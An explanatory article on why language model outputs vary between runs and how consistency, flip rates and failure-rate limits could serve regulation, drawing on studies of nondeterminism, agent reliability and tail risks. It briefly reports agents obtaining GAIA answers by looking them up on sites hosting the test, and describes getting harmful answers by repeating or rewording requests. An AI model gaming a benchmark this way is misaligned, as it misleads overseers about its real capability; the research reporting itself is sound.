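# Test-retest reliability of language model outputs as a basis for compliance

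## Why a language model gives different answers to the same question

Test-retest reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. Psychologists use it to judge questionnaires and exams. For a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it means how consistently repeated runs of the same prompt give the same result under the same settings. A run is one complete answer to a prompt, or one complete pass through a test. Reliability matters for regulation because regulators have to rely largely on tests to judge whether a model is safe or fair enough, and a model that passes a test today may fail it tomorrow. Another question is whether stable output should itself count as evidence of compliance.

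OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) shows five answers from an early ChatGPT model to the same request for a short news excerpt about a journey to Mars. In one, a NASA spacecraft entered orbit around the planet. In another, SpaceX had launched the first crewed mission the day before. Two described the Perseverance rover's landing, and the fifth described its discovery of ancient riverbeds. Five more requests used two settings that are supposed to remove the randomness. The answers all described the rover's landing in much the same words, but only two matched exactly.

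### From scores to words

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write it as

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At 0.5 they are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Lowering the temperature thus concentrates the probability on the favourite. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

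At a temperature above zero, the software picks each token at random according to the probabilities. A starting number, the seed, determines the sequence of random draws. Reusing the seed repeats the draws, but the selected token can still change if the probabilities shift. In the example, the first token covers the range from 0 to 0.6652, so a draw of 0.6650 selects it. If that share shrinks to 0.6649, the same draw selects the second token.

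A change in one token can alter the rest of the answer because the model computes each new set of scores from the text so far, including that token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

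Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured what happens after a split of this kind. They ran requests through a smaller model one at a time, then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after it most pairs had almost no further stretch in common. Runs diverge sooner with agents, which act in many steps and read the results of their own actions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that runs of coding agents often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to use different strategies for solving the task.

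### Why temperature zero still varies

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the Feynman answers must have differed because the scores changed between runs. This happens because computers store numbers with limited precision (floating-point arithmetic) and round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the total. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

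A language model gives different answers to the same question mainly because the number of requests its server handles at once varies. The server groups many users' requests into a batch and processes them together, and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. The model's calculations for one user therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. This usually has no visible effect, but it can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores. A popular explanation is that the parallel processors inside a graphics chip, or GPU, may finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is mostly wrong for language models, since one matrix multiplication repeated a thousand times on the same GPU gave the same bits every time.

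*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs also changes responses. The problem is worst in reasoning models because they write out long reasoning before they answer, so an early rounding difference can affect more of the text that follows.

Setting the temperature to zero does not necessarily reduce the variation in test scores. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks, both at zero and at the temperature each model's developer recommends, and the spread between runs was never smaller at zero. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved between 18.2% and 21.4% of the tasks at zero, depending on the run. It also solved far fewer tasks at zero, averaging 20.4% against 31.4% at a temperature of 1. A tester who chose zero for repeatability would have measured a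 system that behaves quite differently from the one its developer recommends.

Outside testers may not be able to set the temperature. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature a user sends, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Setting a seed is a weak substitute. OpenAI introduced its seed setting with the warning "Determinism is not guaranteed". It also added a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the combination of model weights and server configuration behind an answer. The five Mars answers all had the same fingerprint but were not quite identical. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns customers that answers can still vary when both seed and fingerprint match, and that longer outputs vary more.

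The model can also change while its name stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve particular models) every hour for more than four months in 2025. Each query sent the single letter "x" and requested one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The researchers looked for shifts far outside the usual variation and found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and seven of the ten providers, with none at OpenAI. Almost all involved open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and which users might have expected to be the most stable. The researchers could not confirm that the models had changed, because they could not see behind the endpoints and their method cannot distinguish a change of model from a change of server software. When they asked some of the providers, two did not reply and two declined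 to give details, though one of those two, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

For compliance, a change in the model being served may be a bigger problem than rounding. Chauvin and colleagues point out that regulators assess a system at the start and then assume that the provider keeps serving the same model. If the provider changes the model, a second test compares two different systems, and the results don't measure the test-retest reliability of either one, whether or not they agree.

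### What batch-invariant computation fixes

Engineers can eliminate the differences caused by rounding by writing kernels that add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. With such kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman answers were identical. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds to process 1,000 short requests to a smaller model, compared with 26 seconds on standard software. A better attention kernel (the part that relates each token to the earlier ones) cut the time to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of the serving engine SGLang built the method into their software within weeks and made it work for random sampling as well as greedy decoding.

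On a shared server, one request that needs a deterministic answer can slow down all the others. Gond and colleagues found that when one request out of eleven needed determinism, the whole batch had to use the slow kernels, and output fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415. Their system generates text the fast way, then recomputes short stretches in a fixed arrangement and goes back to any point where the two results differ, so the overhead grows only with the share of requests that need determinism. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch invariance slowed every operation measured, and pads batches to a constant size instead.

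This overhead has since fallen considerably. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese developer's model, describes the overhead of batch-invariant text generation as negligible. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, kept most of the fast kernels and fixed only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel is used. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of two widely used engines. Overhead is no longer much of a reason to forgo repeatable output within a single installation.

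Xin and colleagues' outputs are guaranteed to match only while the model, the deployment and the tuned values stay fixed, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that real services often mix several types of GPU and several versions of the software. Batch invariance also doesn't prevent answers from changing when the model is silently updated or a user phrases the question differently. Even a repeatable answer is only one sample of what the model could produce. If a model fails on some prompt in 10% of random runs, fixing the seed and the arithmetic makes it fail on that prompt every time or never, depending on the seed, and a tester who uses a single seed can't tell that the other result was possible.

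### Reliability, validity and what has to stay the same

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) adapts the vocabulary of psychological testing to language models. Test-retest reliability is the consistency of answers across independent runs with the same prompt and settings. Rewording reliability, which psychologists call parallel-forms reliability, is consistency across differently worded prompts with the same meaning. Lin adds the stability of results across settings and model versions, which has no counterpart in tests of people. According to Lin, setting the temperature to zero does not remove the need for retesting, and it leaves sensitivity to wording untested. Some software also stores an answer and returns the copy when it receives the same prompt again, so the answers agree perfectly but provide no evidence of the model's reliability.

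A perfectly repeatable test may still not be valid, meaning that it may not measure what it is supposed to measure. Lin recounts a case in which GPT-4 scored 97.5% on a puzzle about what another person believes, but 0% when the object in the story was on a box instead of in it. Even if the first score had been the same on every run, it would have been poor evidence that the model could reason about beliefs.

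A legal rule requiring "the same result" would have to specify whether it means the same text, the same final answer or the same overall score. Xin and colleagues put 1,319 school mathematics problems to a Qwen model on a standard server under three levels of load. The text of the response changed on 790 of the problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. For a Llama model, the figures were 484 and 16. The Qwen model's overall accuracy stayed within about a third of a percentage point, because about as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The Qwen system would therefore count as unstable on most of the problems under a rule requiring identical text, but would show almost no instability under a rule based only on total scores.

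A computer can check whether answers have identical text. Requiring identical text also lets an auditor with the same deployment rerun a request and confirm that the declared model produced the answer, but it counts a changed comma as a failure. Identical meaning is closer to what most users care about, but harder to verify. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct birthplaces for Feynman, and somebody has to decide whether they are equivalent. OpenAI's demonstration approximated this comparison by converting each Mars answer into a list of numbers representing its content and measuring the average distance between the lists, which fell from 0.114 to 0.045 under the stricter settings. Identical decision means that each run falls into the same category, such as refusing a harmful request or complying with it, or approving a loan application or rejecting it. Harm usually occurs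 at this level. Checking decisions requires a grader, either a person or a model, to classify each run, and graders' classifications also vary.

### Measuring disagreement

A run fails if its output counts as wrong or harmful under the test, and otherwise it passes. If runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance that the first of two runs fails and the second passes is p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For a failure rate of 10%, that is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. It is also 18% for a failure rate of 90%, so the disagreement rate cannot distinguish a model that usually passes from one that usually fails.

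The formula applies to each prompt separately, and using the average failure rate over a whole test can give the wrong result. For example, one model might have a 10% chance of failing each prompt, while another always fails the same tenth of the prompts and never fails the rest. Both have an overall failure rate of 10%, but two runs of the first model disagree on 18% of prompts on average, and two runs of the second never disagree. The first model has only within-prompt variance (variation between runs of the same prompt), and the second has only between-prompt variance (variation because some prompts fail more often than others).

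Two further measures come from tests of coding and other agents. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a single prompt, these are 1 − pᵏ and (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several times and keep whatever works, while pass^k suits a safety requirement, where one bad output in a series may be enough to do harm. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The gap can be much larger. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test on business tasks, Kimi-K3 had a pass@20 of 93.89% and a pass^20 of 17.60%.

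Testers do not know p, so they must estimate reliability from recorded runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimate of pass@k, which is the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs that contain at least one success. Ten runs form 45 possible pairs. If seven of the runs succeed, three pairs contain no success, so pass@2 is 42/45, or 93.3%. The same method can be used for pass^2. Both runs succeed in 21 pairs, so pass^2 is 21/45, or 46.7%.

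The flip rate is the share of prompts whose classified result changes at least once across a set of runs. A prompt flips unless all its runs fail or all of them pass, so with k runs the probability is 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ. That is exactly pass@k minus pass^k, and DeepSWE-preview's figures imply a flip rate of 37.4% over five runs. For a model that fails every prompt 10% of the time, the measures develop like this:

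| Runs (k) | pass@k | pass^k | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0% | 81.0% | 18.0% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 34.9% | 65.1% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

A flip rate is the share of prompts on which a model's runs do not all agree. Adding runs can raise it but never lower it, even when the model is unchanged, so flip rates from studies with different designs are not directly comparable. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested whether small models refused 876 harmful requests, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as grader. Over five seeds, Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 5.1% of the prompts at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1. Over all 20 combinations of four temperatures and five seeds, it flipped on 27.3%. The last figure includes the runs behind the other two, so it could not have been lower than either. The chance that two runs disagree does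 not have this problem, because adding runs makes the estimate more precise without changing its expected value.

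## The case for requiring consistent outputs

Some researchers regard a system that handles the same request differently from run to run as defective, even if its average performance is good. The fullest argument for this view comes from safety engineering. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) surveys how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and railways judge whether equipment is dependable. Four criteria recur across these industries under different names: whether the system behaves the same way each time (consistency), whether it copes with abnormal conditions (robustness), whether its failures are foreseeable (predictability), and how much harm those failures do (safety).

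Aviation and nuclear power treat variation as a fault in itself. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires flight-critical programs to be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Nuclear safety systems must respond the same way, within tight time limits, whenever conditions call for a shutdown. Determinism also makes testing more informative, because if a flight computer always responds to an input in the same way, one passed test of that input covers every later flight under the same conditions. A language model that passes a test once may fail it on the next run, so a single pass is weaker evidence of how it will behave later.

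The analogy has limits, some of which Rabanser and colleagues point out. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. That requires an agreed definition of failure, a known pattern of use and a bounded set of conditions, and AI agents currently lack all three. The researchers therefore offer their measures as a first step towards a proper engineering standard. Aviation's best-known target, less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, also limits failures rather than variation, so someone could accept the analogy and still prefer to regulate failure rates.

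### What the Princeton study measured

The first version of the study, from February 2026, took over 500 benchmark runs and covered 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and late 2025. The Princeton researchers turned each model into an agent and gave it two tests. GAIA consists of 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for a simulated airline and can change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26.

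Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed it. In further runs the researchers reworded the instructions, injected faults into a fifth of the tool calls or changed the format of the data. They calculated twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Success or failure, the mix of actions, the order of actions, and the resources used, across runs of the same task |
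| Robustness | Accuracy under tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, how well it separates successes from failures, and a score combining the two |
| Safety | The share of tasks without a rule violation, and the severity of the violations |

The order of actions matters even when the outcome is the same. An agent may complete every sale correctly even if it sometimes charges the customer's card before checking the stock and sometimes afterwards. But if something interrupts it halfway, the customer may or may not have paid for an item the shop doesn't have.

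Outcome consistency, the measure closest to test-retest reliability, depends on the share of a task's runs that succeed. If that share is p̂, the task's score is

(2p̂ − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An airline agent that grants the same refund request on three attempts and refuses it on two would score 0.04 on that task. The formula is equivalent to 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), which is one minus twice the probability 2p(1 − p) that two runs disagree, with p̂ as the estimate.

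The February version used a different formula, which contained a mistake. It compared the variance between a task's runs with the largest variance possible at that success rate, but overestimated the variance between runs by a quarter. Every task with mixed results therefore got a negative score, which the software replaced with zero. The old score was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, or one minus the flip rate. *New Paper*, a summary for general readers by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, which implies that agents flipped on 25% to 70% of tasks.

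Readers spotted the mistake, and the researchers corrected it in the final version. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, now lists 15 agents with outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. These are higher than the old scores mainly because a task no longer counts as a complete failure when one run differs from the rest. The researchers also blocked three ways agents could get GAIA's answers, including looking them up on websites that host the test.

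Even the corrected measure does not capture all that people mean by consistency, because it compares successes and failures, not the answers themselves. In 2024, a New York City chatbot gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. Rabanser and colleagues include this among the failures their measures could have revealed in advance, and suggest the chatbot would have had low outcome consistency. Under their formula, though, ten wrong answers count as ten failures, so the chatbot would get a perfect score of 1 on that question.

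The study's main finding is that accuracy rose steadily with newer models while reliability improved only slightly. Overall reliability is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic violation. The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models, and the pattern held. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. On the airline test, accuracy rose from 60.3% for an agent using GPT-5.2 to 79.5% for one using GPT-5.5, while outcome consistency rose from 0.795 to 0.829, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

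Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability arises because accuracy had much further to rise. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds 16.7% of the time but has an overall reliability of 0.69, compared with 0.87 for the most reliable agent. Rabanser and colleagues note that agents would be fully reliable in three years if the trend continued in a straight line, but they don't expect it to, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

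Outcome consistency also looks better on the dashboard than the overall finding suggests. The four most accurate agents have the four highest scores, between 0.81 and 0.87. The fifth highest, 0.80, belongs to the least accurate agent, which is consistent largely because it nearly always fails. A rule based only on outcome consistency would rank it above ten more accurate agents. These results support the Princeton study's recommendation to measure consistency alongside accuracy, but they do not support measuring consistency instead.

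### Failures that stay put and failures that move

The researchers' strongest argument for consistency is that an operator can work around predictable failures. Suppose two customer service agents each handle 1,000 requests and get 900 right. The first fails on all 100 requests that involve a partly used ticket and on no others. The operator can send those customers to human staff, and the agent will make no mistakes on the rest. The second agent has a 10% chance of failing on any request. Withdrawing the kinds of request it failed in testing would not lower its failure rate, because it fails just as often on the others. Staff would have to check all 1,000 answers to catch its 100 errors.

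Intermittent failures are also harder to repair. A developer can reproduce a consistent failure at will, change the agent, and see immediately whether the change worked. If a failure occurs in only 10% of runs, the next run will be clean 90% of the time even if the developer has changed nothing. The developer would need 29 clean runs in a row to bring the chance of seeing no failures in an unrepaired agent below 5%.

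This argument depends on someone being able to recognise in advance the requests on which the agent will fail. A list of failed test tasks is not enough, because real customers will ask for other things. The failures must share a feature that the operator can detect beforehand. The agents' stated confidence is little help, since for most models on the airline test it was no better than chance at telling successes from failures.

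Majority voting can reduce failures that occur on some runs but not others. If each run independently fails 10% of the time, the majority of five runs will be wrong only 0.86% of the time. Voting can't remove a failure that happens on every run, and it requires collecting the answers before anyone acts on them. For example, an airline can ask an agent five times whether a customer qualifies for a refund and act on the majority answer, but it can't let the agent issue the refund on every run.

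On March 31, 2026, the Princeton University researchers responded to a draft guide to benchmark testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* asked NIST to list reliability alongside capability as a standard objective of testing and to make repeated runs a basic requirement of test protocols. The draft guide had presented the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

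Several of their requests concern what testers report:

- how much results vary between runs of each task, and whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time
- how results change when testers vary the wording or the environment
- the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, as well as the averages
- transcripts of the runs, so that others can look for violations that a final score would hide
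- whether the agent will act alone or a person will review its work, since 90% accuracy may be enough in the second case but not in the first

They also asked NIST to warn against presenting a single run as proof of reliable capability.

These are requests for measurement and disclosure in a voluntary guide. The researchers favour thresholds, which they compare with the reliability targets that aircraft systems must meet before entering service. They suggest that organisations could set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot phase. Neither document proposes a number for consistency. Rabanser and colleagues give a figure only for accuracy. They think reliability would stop being an issue in unsupervised, high-stakes work at an accuracy somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%, which they don't expect agents based on language models to reach on their current path.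 Their case for consistency therefore applies to systems that still fail fairly often. If failures were rare enough, it would matter much less whether they occurred on the same tasks each time.

### Decisions that an auditor can reproduce

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) point out in *LLM Output Drift* that a bank may have to explain a decision to an examiner months or years later. If the bank's model rejects a loan application, then approves the same application when run again, the bank can't easily tell whether the rejection was due to the applicant's finances or to chance. The applicant will find it hard to contest the decision for the same reason. Unstable output also creates work, because staff have to check it by hand.

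Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, tested five models on three tasks. The models answered questions about the annual filings of three large American banks, wrote database queries from plain-language requests, and produced short client messages in a fixed format. Each model did each task 16 times at a temperature of 0 and 16 times at 0.2, which makes 480 runs. Two outputs counted as consistent only if their text was identical. At temperature zero, the consistency rates were:

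| Model | Questions on filings | Database queries | Client messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are suitable for all regulated tasks. They class the 120-billion-parameter model as "non-compliant" and attribute its instability to its architecture and scale.

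That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. The 12.5% is two runs out of 16, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 36%. The difference from the small models is too large to be chance, but the interval for their 16 out of 16 extends down to 80.6%, so they might still vary in almost one run in five. The experiment included only one model of the largest size, GPT-OSS-120B, and it differed from the others in more than size. For example, it is a reasoning model, and longer outputs have more chances to diverge. Large models can also be made fully repeatable, since the Qwen model that Thinking Machines Lab made repeatable was about twice as large.

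Identical text is also a much stricter standard than the argument about loans needs. A bank has to be able to show that the same application leads to the same decision, but two rejection letters can differ in wording. None of the IBM tasks involved a credit decision, so we can't tell from the experiment how often GPT-OSS-120B would have reached different decisions on the same application. Khatchadourian and Franco write that regulators demand identical outputs, but the official guidance they quote calls for "consistent and traceable" decisions and proper documentation, which doesn't obviously require identical outputs.

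An earlier study of financial tasks found more stability where it mattered. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran three older OpenAI models 50 times over 50 days and collected more than 3.4 million outputs. When deciding whether a sentence in a company report was forward-looking, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer in all 50 runs for over 92% of the sentences. The models were less consistent when sorting US central bank statements into several categories. Their summaries kept nearly the same meaning from run to run, but the length typically varied by 8% to 15%.

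Wang and Wang also found that newer models were not always more consistent, and that taking the majority answer of three to five runs removed much of the variation. Compared with human experts, the models were more consistent in over half of the cases and less consistent in under 9%. Even on sentences that divided the experts, repeated runs of the same model agreed at least 96.8% of the time. This supports a consistency requirement by suggesting that it would often be achievable. The danger is that when a model classifies a sentence the same way every time, an auditor can't tell from its outputs that competent people disagree about the answer.

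### Why a log may not be enough

A bank might avoid the problem by saving the original output. A log of the prompt, answer, model version and source documents is better evidence of what the system did than a rerun. A rerun shows only what the system does now, and may be impossible if the provider has changed or withdrawn the model.

Supporters of consistency want logs too. Khatchadourian and Franco's system keeps an unalterable record of every run, including which version of each document the model used, so that a bank can replay a decision after the documents have changed. The Princeton researchers told NIST that their safety analysis would have been impossible without transcripts. From the transcripts, they found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation on the airline test.

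Reproducibility lets an auditor check the log with an exact rerun and also test what would have happened if the facts had been different. Suppose an applicant believes the bank rejected her because of her postcode. If the system always gives the same answer to the same application, the auditor can change the postcode, run the application once more and see whether the decision changes. The auditor can't learn this from the log, because it contains only the application she made.

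An auditor can still test whether an applicant's postcode affects a bank's approval decisions when the system's outputs vary, but the test takes more runs than it would with a consistent system. If the true approval rate is 30% with the applicant's own postcode and 50% with another, the auditor would need about 90 runs with each postcode to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The bank would also have to keep the same model available until the runs were finished.

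Comparing a single pair of deterministic runs can still mislead an auditor. Any change to the application slightly alters the scores from which the model chooses its words, so changing the postcode might flip a borderline decision even if the model does not systematically favour one area over another. To rule this out, the auditor would have to test several postcodes and several wordings of the application, though each version needs only one run.

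## The case for limiting failure rates instead

A bank's loan system can give the same wrong answer to an application on every run. Regulators could limit how often a system fails and how much harm its failures do, instead of requiring its answers to agree across runs. On this view, repeated runs are a way to measure the failure rate, and agreement between them has no value of its own.

Limiting failure rates fits the engineering definition of reliability, which is the probability of working without failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply this definition to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. Under this definition, two answers can differ in every word and both count as successes, while a system that always gives the same wrong answer has a reliability of zero.

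### Consistent but wrong

Psychologists treat consistency as a precondition for validity, and Lin advises researchers to establish that a measurement is stable before asking whether it is valid. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), if a personality test has a test-retest reliability of 0.40, its correlation with a perfectly measured outcome can't exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. Reliability sets no corresponding minimum, so even a test with a reliability of 1 may have no correlation with the outcome. Measuring consistency can therefore disqualify an instrument but can't show that it works.

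Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, measured the gap between consistency and accuracy. They showed four chatbots eye-test charts made up of the letter E turned in different directions. On some charts every E pointed the same way, so a consistent reader should report the same direction for each one, even if that direction is wrong. Gemini in its fast mode did this on 96% of trials, but its accuracy over all the E charts was only 43.0%. GPT in its fast mode was 100% consistent and 97.0% accurate. Both models would have passed a consistency check. The researchers measured agreement within a single reply, not between runs, but repeated runs would have the same problem if a model kept reporting the same wrong direction.

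Another kind of consistency may be associated with more errors. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more medical mistakes of a kind that physicians had confirmed. Ten models are too few to explain this association, and the study measured agreement between two tasks, not across repeated runs, so it doesn't show that stable runs are dangerous.

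The psychometric rule also applies to instruments, and the instrument here is the safety test, not the model. The model's variation is part of what the test should measure, and a test can reliably measure an inconsistent model's failure rate. If a model fails 1% of the time, a test of 10,000 independent runs would usually put the rate between 0.8% and 1.2%, and a second test would give nearly the same figure, even though nobody could predict the result of any one run.

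### Two models with the same failure rate

Suppose model A always fails on 1 prompt in 100 and never fails on the others. Model B has a 1% chance of failing on every prompt. Both have a failure rate of 1%, but they differ in other ways:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts on which it can fail | 1% | 100% |
| Chance that two runs of a prompt agree | 100% | 98.02% |
| Expected failures on 1,000 random prompts, one run each | 10 | 10 |
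| Chance that a random prompt fails at least once in 100 runs | 1% | 63.4% |

In ordinary use, the two models fail equally often if people send model A its failing prompts as often as any others. If those prompts make up 5% of real requests, model A fails five times as often as model B, whose failure rate stays at 1% whatever people ask. If nobody sends those prompts, model A never fails.

Asking again usually exposes an error by model B, but never one by model A. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) similarly distinguishes the harms: an error that a model consistently repeats spreads misinformation, while varying answers confuse people, erode trust and let people pick the answer they prefer.

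Model B is much worse under repeated attempts, because someone who sends it the same harmful request 100 times has a 63.4% chance of getting harmful instructions at least once. Real models can behave like this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. With one greedy run per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 runs per request at a temperature of 1, Llama had answered 74.0% harmfully at least once and Qwen 63.9%. These figures depend heavily on the grader. One that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag 63% of requests at least once over that many runs, even if every answer were harmless.

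Model A withstands this kind of persistence only while the person keeps the same wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested, and the estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. Once somebody finds a wording on which model A fails, that wording will work every time for anyone who copies it.

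Model A's failures are also easier to fix or block, and there is some evidence that real failures cluster in the same way. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems, changing only the names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. A single value accounted for 86% of a Qwen model's failures on another problem and 81% of a Gemini model's on a third. But the researchers counted a failure only when a majority vote over several answers was wrong, which removes many errors that vary from run to run. The clustering became stronger as they added answers to the vote.

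Neither model is safer in every situation. A rule that certified consistency would always favour model A, even if its failing prompts were the most popular ones. A limit on the average failure rate would treat the models as equal, even though an attacker who repeats a request will usually have more success with model B. To tell the models apart, a regulator needs the failure rate for each prompt, which requires running each prompt repeatedly.

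### The arithmetic of rare failures

The chance that k independent runs all pass is pass^k, or (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the failure rate. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A system with a failure rate of 0.1% has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 runs. A service that handles a million requests a day with a failure rate of one in a million has the same chance of failing at least once each day. When someone repeats one prompt, the calculation has to use that prompt's own failure rate. Using model A's average of 1% would give a 63.4% chance of a failure in 100 repeats of a random prompt, but the true chance is 1%.

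The same formula gives a limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. A system with failure rate p passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 such runs. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million would take about ten million runs.

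The 3/n limit assumes independent runs, which in practice means a new prompt for each run. Suppose a tester runs 30 prompts ten times each and sees no failures in the 300 runs. Model B would pass this test 4.9% of the time, so the 1% limit is sound for models like it. Model A would pass 74% of the time, because the test has only 30 chances to include one of its failing prompts. Repeating a prompt shows how its result varies, but testers still need to test more prompts.

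### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Developers can't run a billion test prompts before releasing a model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the worst failures from a much smaller test. They estimate each prompt's probability of failure, which may be tiny but still differs between prompts, instead of recording only whether the prompt fails. They then use extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to estimate the failure probability of the riskiest prompt in a larger set.

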